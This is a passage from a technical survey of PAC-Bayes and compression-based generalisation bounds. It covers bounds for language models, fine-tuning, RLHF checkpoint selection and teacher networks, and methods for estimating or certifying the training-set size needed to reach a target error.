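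With so many examples, the researchers no longer had to damage the model to get a useful bound. Rounding the weights of an already trained model to a few bits each was enough:

| Model | What n counts | Bound, bits per token | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights, trained in compressed form | 8 million documents | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights, rounded after training | 9 billion tokens | 7.61 | 15.62 |
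| GPT-2, 774 million weights, rounded after training | 9 billion tokens | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights, 2 bits each | 1.2 trillion tokens | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights, 2 bits each | 1.2 trillion tokens | 6.39 | 14.97 |

Larger models have looser bounds here because their codes are longer. At two bits per weight, LLaMA2-70B takes 140 billion bits, or 97 billion nats. With 1.2 trillion tokens, this code length adds about 20 percentage points to the bound on first-choice errors, bringing it to 58.3%. For the 7-billion-weight model, the code length adds only about 6 points and the bound is 47.5%, although the larger model probably makes fewer mistakes on the training text. Reducing the amount added for the larger model to 5 points would take 200 tokens per nat, or about 19 trillion tokens.

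To check that the bounds reflect more than word frequencies, Lotfi and colleagues computed them for Markov chains, which store how often each token follows the previous few. The best chain used one token of context and had a bound of 10.5 bits. Chains with more context did worse because their tables of counts take more bits to store. GPT-2's bound was 7.6 bits with 1,024 tokens of context and 7.9 bits with only four. GPT-2's bound therefore reflects much more than a table of word pairs, but very little of what the model does with long passages.

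### Scaling up text and weights together

Azuma's inequality has the same weakness as Hoeffding's, because its margin ignores how much the loss actually varies. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, replaced it with an inequality that uses the variation observed in the training data. Let C be the code length in nats per token, including a small term for the confidence, and V the size of the vocabulary. With losses in nats, their bound on the token-level loss is the training loss plus

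C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + (the loss added by rounding the weights),

where Σ measures how much the loss varies around the model's own expectation. The term √(2C) is the price of mixing in the uniform distribution. The largest term now shrinks in proportion to C, where Azuma's inequality gives √C. This too is a point-mass bound for tokens in their training contexts.

C depends on how developers scale their models. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, training on about 20 tokens per weight gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computing. At three bits per weight, C is then 3 ln 2/20, or 0.10 nats per token, whatever the size of the model. Finzi and colleagues put typical values into the formula and got a bound 1.8 nats above a training loss of about 2, while random guessing gives a loss of 11. Azuma's inequality would add about 3.1 nats in the same case.

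If text and weights grow in proportion, a larger n does not reduce the main terms of the bound, because the code grows just as fast. For the terms C ln V and √(2C) to add up to half a nat, C must fall to 0.025. At three bits per weight, this takes about 82 tokens per weight, four times the usual ratio, or about 570 billion tokens for a model with 7 billion weights.

Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on the Pythia models, whose training text and intermediate versions are public. They used models with up to several billion weights and rounded each weight to four bits. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion weights, because rounding degraded it too much. Among the rest, the bound improved with size because the larger models' loss varied less and rounding degraded them less.

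They also argue that the information in a model grows more slowly than its number of weights. Their argument uses a sender and a receiver who start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes each token with the current model, and then both train on it, so at the end the receiver has the whole text and the trained model. The total length of the message is the sum of the losses during training. Subtracting the length of the same text encoded with the finished model leaves an estimate of the information in the model. On the Pythia models, this estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of weights. It was larger than the four-bit file size for every model they tested, and they expect it to become smaller only at 20 to 30 billion weights.

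This estimate does not give a certificate, because it subtracts the length of one particular encoding of the text, and a shorter encoding may exist. If one does, the estimate subtracts too much and understates the information in the model. The bounds with four-bit files don't have this problem, because anyone can measure the file's size.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on a smaller data set for a particular task. The prior can then be centred at the pretrained weights, so the divergence measures only how far fine-tuning moves them. This prior is valid if the fine-tuning examples were not in the pretraining text, which is hard to confirm for public data sets that have been on the web for years.

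For image networks, *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* reports that starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet lowered the CIFAR-10 error bound from 58.2% to 35.1%. Most of the improvement came from the implied training error, which fell from 32% to 14%, while the code describing the network shrank only from 1.2 to 1.0 KB.

In 2023, Lotfi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on two standard language tasks, using low-rank updates restricted to 30,000 trainable parameters. On QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing, the error bound was 35.3% from pretrained weights and 71.7% from random ones. On CoLA, which tests whether a sentence is grammatical, the bounds were 38.9% and 53.4%. The researchers compare these with the 50% error of random guessing. But always giving the more common answer has an error of only about 37% on QQP, where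 about 63% of the pairs are different questions, and about 30% on CoLA, where about 70% of the sentences are acceptable. Of the bounds from pretrained weights, the one for QQP is only slightly better than this baseline and the one for CoLA is worse.

Certificates are hard to get for fine-tuned models because fine-tuning sets are small. If each of 30,000 numbers takes one of seven equally common values, the code is 58,400 nats long, and certifying an error rate of at most 5% takes 1.14 million examples even with no training errors. To get the same certificate from 1,000 examples with no errors, the change to the model would have to fit into 70 bits.

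Other recent fine-tuning bounds give only the rate at which the error shrinks with n. *LENSLLM* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound from PAC-Bayes theory in which the penalty grows with the distance each layer moved from its pretrained weights, weighted by the curvature of the loss in that direction. The main term falls as 1/√n if the curvature stays the same. The bound does not give a certified sample size, because it contains the largest curvature over all possible examples and a remainder of order n^(−3/4) with no stated constant. The paper's experiments test a related formula for forecasting the loss of a fine-tuned model.

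Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a PAC-Bayes theorem in *FragileFlow* for a general posterior over the trainable parameters, with the pretrained weights held fixed. For multiple-choice questions altered by, for example, typing errors, it bounds how much probability the model gives to wrong answers when it is mistaken or only narrowly right, for whichever correct option has the worst result. Li and colleagues measured this quantity before and after adding their training method, but did not compute the bound. Its constants are so large that, with four answer options and 95% confidence, the penalty stays above five percentage points until there are about 272,000 examples for each correct option, even if the divergence is zero.

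### Choosing a checkpoint

Developers often save several versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and keep the one that scores best. The KL divergence in the PAC-Bayes bound is then easy to calculate. In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) analyse this case for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, a reward model learns from people's preferences between answers, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The penalty that keeps the language model close to a reference model is also a KL divergence, but between distributions over answers instead of weights.

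If M checkpoints are fixed before the evaluation and the prior is uniform over them, the KL divergence from choosing one is at most ln M nats. Suppose the evaluation uses n prompts with one answer each, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the penalty has zero weight. Keeping the sampling error below 0.05 with 95% confidence then takes 4,060 prompts for a single checkpoint, 6,460 for the best of 20 and 9,590 for the best of 1,000. The general theorem does not have the ln n term that appears in McAllester's and Maurer's bounds. A union bound over the M checkpoints also proves the checkpoint result, so that result does not depend on the missing term.

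Several answers to one prompt, like tokens in one document, are not independent samples. Tang and colleagues treat the error from sampling prompts separately from the error from sampling answers, and extra answers reduce only the second. Even with unlimited answers per prompt, their bound for the best of 20 checkpoints still requires 1,610 prompts. For a fixed total number of answers, it is best to generate one per prompt. If processing a new prompt takes eight times as much compute as generating an answer, their rule gives four answers per prompt.

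The bound contains two more terms that do not shrink with more prompts. One comes from clipping extreme values of the penalty to stabilise training. The other is the error of the reward model, multiplied by a factor that grows as the language model's answers move away from those on which the reward model was trained. If the reward model's typical error is 0.1 and the factor is 2, this term is 0.2, four times the sampling error that 6,460 prompts guarantee. Tang and colleagues give their main results as formulas and do not evaluate them on any real model. The reward model's error usually cannot be observed, because people's comparisons do not reveal the true reward of an answer.

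## 2018 to 2026: estimating the sample size before training

The formulas so far compute a sample size from a KL divergence and a training error. Both are known only after training, so someone deciding how much data to collect has neither. Measuring them by first training on a small sample can give a sample size that is far too large or far too small.

### Extrapolating from a pilot run

Suppose that a learner never makes training errors and that its divergence from the prior is 50 ln n. A pilot run on 1,000 examples gives 345 nats. With a 5% target, the binary KL bound then requires (345 + 8)/0.0513, or about 6,890 examples. But once the learner has trained on 6,890 examples, its divergence is 442 nats and the bound is 6.3%. The certified sample size has to satisfy

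n = [50 ln n + ln(2√n/δ)] / 0.0513,

and the solution is 9,040.

Holding the divergence fixed gives an estimate of 6,890 examples, which is too low because certifying a risk of 5% takes 9,040. The bound is also loose, so the learner's actual risk may fall to 5% long before 9,040 examples. The figure of 6,890 is therefore neither a sufficient sample size nor an estimate of the necessary one.

Repeating the procedure repairs it in this case. Training on 6,890 examples and recalculating gives 8,780, the next round gives 9,010, and each round removes almost nine tenths of the remaining error. Whether this works depends on how fast the divergence grows, and a single pilot run contains no information about that. The next table starts every row from the same 345 nats at 1,000 examples:

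| How the divergence grows | KL at n = 500 | KL at n = 1,000 | Certified n, no training errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 345 | 345 | 6,890 |
| As ln n | 311 | 345 | 9,040 |
| As √n | 244 | 345 | 45,700 |
| As n | 173 | 345 | no n is enough |

In the last row, the bound stays above 29% however large the sample, as happens when a network memorises random labels. A second pilot run on half of the data would usually show which row applies, and it needs no extra data.

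The training error can also rise with sample size, because a model of fixed size that fits 1,000 examples perfectly may not fit 40,000. If the divergence grows as 50 ln n and the training error at the larger size is 2%, the certified sample size is about 44,800, more than six times the pilot estimate.

### Why the divergence often grows like ln n

Classical statistics predicts the form 50 ln n for a model with 100 weights. With n examples, each weight can typically be determined to within a distance proportional to 1/√n. The posterior is then narrower than the prior by a factor proportional to √n in each direction, which adds ½ ln n nats per weight to the KL divergence. For d weights the total is (d/2) ln n plus a constant. The same term appears in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for choosing between statistical models.

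This argument fails for neural networks, where many settings of the weights compute the same function and the data leave some directions completely undetermined. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, use a theory that Sumio Watanabe built for such models with tools from algebraic geometry. The starting point is the identity behind the Gibbs posterior. For a fixed β, the smallest possible value of βn·r(Q) + KL(Q‖P) is −ln W, where W is the average of exp(−βn·r(h)) over the prior. If one measures errors relative to the best predictor, then for large n

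−ln W = τ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a remainder that stays bounded.

The number τ is the real log canonical threshold, and m is a positive integer that describes how the best settings of the weights intersect. The training-error part of −ln W settles near τ as n grows, so the divergence of the Gibbs posterior grows like τ ln n. In a regular model τ is d/2 and m is 1, but τ can be much smaller in an overparameterised model.

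The difference appears in a model with two weights, a and b, whose output depends only on the product ab. If the best product is zero, every point with a = 0 or b = 0 is equally good, and these points form a cross instead of a single spot. Here τ is ½ and m is 2, whereas a regular model with two weights has τ = 1. At 10,000 examples, the growing terms total 2.4 nats for this model and 9.2 nats for the regular one.

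One can also find τ from the prior. If the prior probability of predictors whose risk is within x of the best shrinks like x^τ as x goes to zero, the same τ multiplies ln n. The expansion leaves out a constant, which can be large. If the prior probability is exactly x^50, the average over the prior gives 50 ln n − 148, and the 148 nats correspond to 2,900 examples at a 5% target.

Watanabe's expansion describes a fixed model as n goes to infinity, which is of little use when the weights outnumber the examples. Wang and Yang prove versions for finite samples and apply them to low-rank matrix completion and ReLU networks. Their bounds limit the excess risk, averaged over the Gibbs posterior, under a condition like Bernstein's. The bounds depend on τ, which is hard to calculate for a realistic network. For planning, the most useful part is probably how the divergence grows with n. Someone with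 three or four pilot runs can fit a constant plus τ ln n to the measured divergences, then use the fitted curve to solve for n. This estimate assumes that the posterior behaves like a Gibbs posterior with a fixed β, which may not hold for a network trained by gradient descent.

### A ceiling on the divergence

In one case the divergence has a ceiling that does not depend on the data, and the bound then gives a sample size in advance. Let Q be the prior restricted to the predictors that make no training errors, which is the posterior in one of McAllester's first theorems. Its divergence is ln(1/P(U)), where U is the set of predictors without training errors. As examples arrive, U shrinks and the divergence rises. But if the labels contain no noise, a perfect predictor never leaves U. Write p for the total prior probability of perfect predictors. Then P(U) is at least p for every sample, and

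KL(Q‖P) ≤ ln(1/p), however large n becomes.

If p is e^(−500), this gives the 500 nats of the running example without any training, and 9,910 examples are enough. Because Q never makes a training error, we can also set β to infinity in advance in Catoni's 2007 bound, which lowers the number of examples needed to 9,807.

A pilot estimate can be far too pessimistic if it ignores the ceiling on the divergence. Suppose that a model has 20 weights, each +1 or −1, that the prior is uniform, and that one setting is perfect while all the others are right half the time. Each example then eliminates about half of the remaining wrong settings and adds about 0.69 nats to the divergence. This growth stops after about 20 examples, at 20 ln 2 = 13.9 nats, and 401 examples are enough to certify a 5% risk. A pilot run on 10 examples would show a divergence of about 6.9 nats that had grown in proportion to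 n, and extrapolating that growth would suggest that no sample is ever large enough.

With noisy labels, there is no perfect predictor to limit the divergence, but the sample size can be planned in a similar way. Suppose that the prior gives probability e^(−500) to predictors that err on 2% of new examples. The prior restricted to that set has a divergence of 500 nats, and the posterior with the smallest bound does at least as well, even though nobody can identify the set. About 41,900 examples would be enough for a 5% certificate if the training error were exactly 2%. Because the training error may be slightly higher by chance, about 45,600 examples are needed for a 95% chance that the certificate will be 5% or lower. Otherwise, the certificate is still valid but slightly above 5%.

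The difficulty is now to find p, which depends on how the prior treats the unknown right answer.

### Teacher networks

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) bounds p for neural networks. It assumes that a small "teacher" network labels the data correctly, and that the learner uses a much larger "student" network of the same depth. The student's weights come from a fixed set of values that includes zero, and the prior is uniform over all weight settings. The learner, called Guess and Check, draws settings from the prior until one fits the training data perfectly.

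Take a network with one hidden layer and no bias terms. The student computes the same function as the teacher if some of its hidden units copy the teacher's units and every other hidden unit has an outgoing weight of zero. The incoming weights of the switched-off units can take any values. So if each weight has v possible values, then

ln(1/p) ≤ (inputs × teacher units + student units) × ln v.

A student network with 784 inputs, as in MNIST, 600 hidden units and weights of −1, 0 or 1 has 471,000 weights. A union bound over all their settings has a complexity term of 517,000 nats, which requires 10.1 million examples for a 5% error target. If a teacher with five hidden units labels the data perfectly, the probability p that uniformly random student weights fit the data satisfies ln(1/p) ≤ 4,966 nats, and 96,900 examples are enough. Doubling the student's width doubles its number of weights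 but adds only 600 outgoing weights that have to be zero, which raises the bound on ln(1/p) by 659 nats and the sample size to 109,700. A uniform distribution over weights therefore strongly favours functions that need few weights, because more weight settings produce them.

The guarantee of Buzaglo and colleagues covers the single network that Guess and Check returns, where the usual PAC-Bayes bound covers the average over Q. Imagine that the learner writes down its random draws before seeing any data. A draw equivalent to the teacher turns up after about 1/p attempts, so the learner is in effect choosing from a list of about 1/p predictors fixed in advance, and the union bound over such a list costs ln(1/p). The length of the list is itself random, but a crude limit on it is enough because it enters through a logarithm. The published formula is

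n > [ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε,

which gives 10,200 examples for 500 nats. A more careful count is possible. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, one of the first ln(2/δ)/p draws is equivalent to the teacher, and a union bound over those draws with the other half of δ gives about 9,850. That is only 40 more than the 9,807 for the average risk.

A related result limits the share of perfectly fitting networks that have high risk. In the 500-nat example with 20,000 training examples, for at least 95% of training samples, networks with risk above 5% make up less than one part in 10^35 of the fitting networks by prior weight. The paper also compares its lemma with a PAC-Bayes bound, and in that comparison it gives KL(Q‖P) as at least ln(1/p). This should be at most ln(1/p), as in the upper bound above, and the paper's conclusion depends on the correct direction.

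Nobody can run Guess and Check at this size, because its success probability is e^(−4966). The result matters for ordinary training only if gradient descent finds networks similar to those the random search would find. Small experiments by Chiang and colleagues in 2023, which Buzaglo and colleagues cite, found that the two methods generalise about equally well. This evidence is encouraging but far from a proof, and no one can run the same comparison on networks of practical size. The result also assumes that the five-unit teacher exists. For real images, no one knows how small a perfect teacher could be, or whether any exists.

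Dziugaite and Roy (2025), in *The Size of Teachers as a Measure of Data Complexity*, dropped the requirement that the teacher be perfect. They gave a short PAC-Bayes proof of the earlier result and extended it to random draws from Gibbs posteriors. The extension compares the student with any teacher, at a price that depends on the teacher's size. This suggests a measure of how complex a data set is. Let C(x) be the size of the smallest network whose risk is at most x. In slides about the work, Dziugaite and Roy give a simplified theorem in which the risk after n examples is at most the smallest value, over all x, of

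x + a constant × √(x·C(x)/n).

A larger teacher has a lower risk x but a larger C(x), and the best size depends on n. If C(x) grows like x^(−p′), the two terms balance when x^(p′+1) is proportional to 1/n, so the risk falls like n^(−1/(p′+1)). Halving the risk then takes 2^(p′+1) times as many examples, which is 4 times for p′ = 1 and 16 times for p′ = 3. If C(x) grows only like a power of ln(1/x), the risk falls like 1/n and halving it takes about twice as many examples. The theorem leaves the constant unspecified, so it predicts how n changes with the target risk but not n itself.

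Measured error can also be used to infer how complex a data set is. If the error of networks on a benchmark falls more slowly than n^(−1/(p′+1)), then C(x) must grow faster than x^(−p′), so the data set has no small teachers of low risk. Dziugaite and Roy use published scaling results this way as evidence that standard benchmarks are complex. This reasoning depends on ordinary training doing about as well as a draw from the Gibbs posterior. If it does worse, the error may fall slowly because of the training method instead of the data.

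The bounds are computable, and the slides list non-vacuous ones for MNIST. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) notes that the method applies only to certain gated networks. Suzuki and colleagues (2020) and Hsu and colleagues (2021) had earlier tried to bound a large network's risk through a smaller one, but their bounds depend on universal constants that nobody can compute, so they cannot give a sample size.

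### How much prior mass a certificate needs

A perfect teacher's prior probability gives a sample size that is enough. Picard-Weibel and colleagues asked the converse question, namely how much probability the prior must give to good predictors before a bound can certify a target. They worked it out for Catoni's early bound, the one that adds λ/(8n) to the training error. With the best Q, this bound equals

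−(ln W)/λ + λ/(8n) + ln(1/δ)/λ,

where W is now the average of exp(−λr(h)) over the prior. For the bound to be at most G, W has to be at least exp(λ²/(8n) − λG)/δ. This threshold is lowest at λ = 4Gn, where it equals exp(−2G²n)/δ. A predictor with a training error well above G adds almost nothing to W, so the prior has to put nearly that much probability on predictors with lower training errors. The precise theorem has a free number α between 0 and 1. The prior must give at least α·exp(−2G²n)/δ to predictors with a training error of at most G/(1−α).

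For 60,000 examples, a target of 1.5% and 96.5% confidence, Picard-Weibel and colleagues find that the prior must give a probability of about 5 × 10^(−12) to predictors with a training error below 1.65%. Their numerical calculation gives a stricter condition, 5.3 × 10^(−11) on predictors below 1%. These probabilities are large for a prior chosen without any information about the data. A model that guesses every MNIST digit at random has a chance below 10^(−50,000) of getting under 1.65%. Very wide and deep networks with random weights do little better, because their output stops depending on the input as depth and width grow, so almost all of their prior probability goes to useless predictors.

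Solving the condition for n gives

n ≥ [ln(1/prior mass) + ln(1/δ)] / (2G²).

For a prior mass of e^(−500) and the running example's target of 5%, this is 100,600, the figure that the early bound gave with its best λ. No posterior can do better with that bound if the rest of the prior consists of bad predictors. A tighter bound needs far less data, as Picard-Weibel and colleagues expect but do not calculate. If the good predictors make no training errors, one can use the infinite β and replace 2G² with −ln(1−G). The first two priors in the next table are their own hypothetical examples for MNIST, and both are generous:

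| Prior | Probability of good predictors | n for a 1.5% target, early bound | n, infinite β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts the digits perfectly, names the ten groups at random | 2.8 × 10^(−7) | 41,000 | 1,200 |
| Sorts them into 20 pure clusters, names each at random | 1.9 × 10^(−20) | 108,000 | 3,200 |
| 500 nats from a perfect predictor | 7 × 10^(−218) | 1.12 million | 33,300 |

MNIST's 60,000 training images are too few for the early bound to certify 1.5% with the second prior, although 3,200 would be enough for the infinite-β bound. With 60,000 images, the early bound can certify 1.5% only if the divergence is at most about 24 nats, whereas the limit for the infinite-β bound is 903 nats.

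These conditions depend only on the distribution of training errors under the prior, not on the size of the network. Picard-Weibel and colleagues use this to explain why the divergence did not grow with the number of weights in experiments where the prior came from part of the data, a result that had puzzled experimenters. A larger network trained on the first part of the data tends to make fewer errors on the second, so there is less to gain by moving the posterior away from the prior.

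In principle, this also lets us forecast the bound by drawing predictors from the prior and counting how many are good. But an event with probability 5 × 10^(−11) takes about 20 billion draws on average to see once, and one with probability e^(−500) would never be seen in practice.

### Where the prior could come from

No calculation can produce a good prior from nothing, which is the central argument of *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026). Suppose a function maps the whole numbers from 0 to 18 to the same range, and we observe that it returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Most people would guess that it returns 0 for 0. But the rule x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), taken modulo 19, also fits all three observations and returns 9 for 0. Each rule belongs to a family of 361 functions. A uniform prior over either family gives a complexity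 term of 5.9 nats, so the union bound is the same for both. Learning theory favours small families but gives no reason to prefer one of these families over the other.

If the prior is uniform over all functions, every possible answer at an unseen input remains equally likely, as in the birthday task. The ceiling of 693 nats is valid there, but 13,680 draws from 1,000 students will almost certainly have included every student, leaving no unseen birthdays to predict by the time the bound gives a guarantee. Ebtekar and colleagues add that experience with earlier tasks does not solve the problem, because going from past tasks to a new one is itself a learning problem and the same counting argument applies to it.

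They propose a universal prior, which gives more weight to functions that short computer programs can compute. The idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s. In the units used here, a perfect predictor with a 721-bit program is about 500 nats from such a prior. The usual objection is that a program's length depends on the programming language, and any function has a short program in some language. The choice of language can account for most of the sample size. Theorists often dismiss the difference as a constant, because a translator of fixed length converts between two languages, but a 1,000-bit translator adds 693 nats, or 13,500 examples at a 5% target and no training errors.

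Ebtekar and colleagues accept that these constants are large, so they measure length relative to everything the learner can already access, such as stored files and existing models, which they call its information vantage point. They prove that another predictor can outperform this kind of induction only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data. Critics such as Sterkenburg dispute whether this kind of induction deserves to be a gold standard. Even those who accept it can't use it to forecast n, because no program can calculate the length of the shortest program in general. The work of Ebtekar and colleagues does agree with that of Picard-Weibel and colleagues on the main point, which is that a bound converts prior probability into a guarantee, but the reason the prior favours good predictors has to come from elsewhere.

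For someone who fine-tunes a language model, the pretrained model is a vantage point of this kind. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Prior Barriers*, treat it as a prior over "concepts", which are possible relations between inputs and responses. The prior barrier B is the log of the ratio between the prior weight of the strongest rival concept and that of the right one. Let E be the average evidence per example, in nats, that separates the right concept from its hardest rival, and let s be the prior probability close to the right concept. To push the posterior probability of the rivals below η, their theorem requires

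n ≥ (8/E) × [B + ln(1/(sη))],

as well as a separate minimum that depends on the confidence. Suppose that E is 0.1 nats and the last logarithm is 5. Without a barrier, 400 examples satisfy the formula, and a barrier of 10 nats raises this to 1,200. On average the evidence would overcome the same barrier after 150 examples, so most of the 1,200 are the proof's allowance for bad luck. The formula explains why rare knowledge takes more fine-tuning data than common knowledge. As a forecast it needs B, E and s, which one can only estimate from the model's behaviour. The researchers use such estimates to choose which instructions to train on, and report better results than seven other selection methods.

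### Forecasts without a guarantee

Most people who need a sample size train on several small samples, measure the error on test data, fit a curve and extend it, rather than using a bound. This forecasts the n at which the actual risk reaches the target, which is usually much smaller than the certified sample size. The curve is usually a power law, possibly with a constant term for error that more data cannot remove.

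Suppose that the test error is 20% after 1,000 examples and 16% after 2,000. A power law without a floor falls by a fifth with each doubling and reaches 5% at about 74,000 examples. If the floor is 4%, the curve through the same two measurements reaches 5% at about 800,000 examples, and if the floor is 5%, the error never reaches 5%. A third run on 4,000 examples would hardly distinguish the first two curves, which predict errors of 12.8% and 13.0%. Measuring an error rate near 13% with a standard error of 0.1 points takes about 113,000 test examples, more than the 74,000 training examples in the first forecast. Extrapolation works best when the target is not far below the errors already measured.

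For large models these curves are called scaling laws, and developers use them to divide a computing budget between model size and data. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws*, say the existing theory behind them lacks rigour and clarity, and develop a more rigorous one for data generated by a two-layer network. The teacher-size theorem is another attempt to explain the curves. Under it, if the error falls by a fifth with each doubling, as in the example, C(x) would have to grow at least about as fast as x^(−2.1).

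Fitting a curve still requires labelled data for the pilot runs. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, try to forecast the curve from 32 labelled examples without any fine-tuning. They first measured the curves for 30 tasks in fields such as law, medicine and finance by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on between 50 and 5,000 examples. Some tasks improved with only 50 examples, while others barely improved until they reached a threshold and then improved sharply. Accuracy before fine-tuning was a poor predictor of which pattern a task would follow. The paper summarises each task by the area under its curve, which plots accuracy against the logarithm of the number of examples, with accuracy rescaled so that 0 is the level before fine-tuning and 1 is about human level.

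To predict the area, Je and Raffel find the examples on which the model is least confident, label 32 of them and compute the gradient for each, which is the direction in which training on that example would change the weights. When the gradients point in similar directions, the examples carry similar information, so the task needs less data than when the gradients conflict. The median similarity between pairs of gradients had a rank correlation of 0.675 with the true area. A linear fit on 29 tasks then predicts the area for the thirtieth, with an average error of 8.6%. Je and Raffel estimate that this typically saves hundreds of unnecessary annotations per task.

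An error of 0.086 in the area A produces a larger error in n. The forecast curve raises the position on the horizontal axis to the power (1−A)/A. If A is 0.75, the task reaches 90% of its possible improvement after about 500 examples. If A is 0.086 lower, it takes about 1,010 examples, and if A is 0.086 higher, about 145. The forecast can therefore distinguish a task that needs a hundred or so examples from one that needs thousands, but it can't estimate the number to within a factor of two. It also assumes that the model reaches its ceiling by 5,000 examples, and the relationship was fitted on one model and mostly on classification and question-answering tasks.

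For fine-tuned models with 30,000 trainable parameters, a 5% certificate took 1.14 million examples, while accuracy on most of the 30 tasks levelled off before 5,000. A sensible plan might use the forecast to decide how much training data to collect, then certify the result on a separate test set, for which a few hundred examples can be enough.

### Adding data until the bound is met

One can also avoid forecasting by collecting data in batches and stopping once the bound reaches the target. An ordinary bound has a new chance to fail at every check, so this requires an anytime-valid bound, one that holds for all sample sizes at once.

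For a single fixed predictor and δ = 0.05, Chernoff's bound, with ln(1/δ) on the right-hand side, holds with probability at least 95% at any n chosen in advance. But if one keeps checking the bound as n grows, it eventually fails with probability 1. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, a classical theorem about how far running averages stray from the mean. For a bound of this form to hold at every n simultaneously, its right-hand side must also include a term that grows at least like ln ln n.

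The union bound over n assigns failure probability 6δ/(π²n²) to sample size n. In the running example with no training errors, this adds 19 nats to the binary KL bound and raises the certified sample size from 9,910 to 10,280.

The binary KL bound can avoid this penalty because, as Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out, its coin-betting version is already anytime-valid. The logarithm of √n, which seemed unnecessary when n was fixed, is more than enough to cover checking the bound after every example. Catoni's 2007 bound is anytime-valid without modification if β is the same for all n. For one predictor, each new example multiplies the quantity whose average is exactly 1 by an independent factor with average 1. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that this quantity ever exceeds 1/δ, and the same limit holds after averaging over the prior. With β = 5, the learner in the running example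 can stop at 9,875 examples.

The learner whose divergence grows as 50 ln n might start with 1,000 examples and add 500 at a time. With the anytime-valid binary KL bound, its certificate is 5.02% at 9,000 examples and drops below 5% at 9,500, where it stops. This doesn't require knowing the growth rate beforehand. Someone using another bound who knows the schedule in advance can split δ equally among the 18 checks, which adds ln 18 = 2.9 nats, or about 56 examples.

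Stopping early does not relax the other conditions. The prior must stay the same across all batches, so the learner may not recentre it on the weights from an earlier batch and then count that batch in the bound. The new examples must also come from the same distribution as the old ones. If people collect more of the cases the current model gets wrong, as they often do to improve it, the sample no longer represents future data and the certificate no longer applies to that data.
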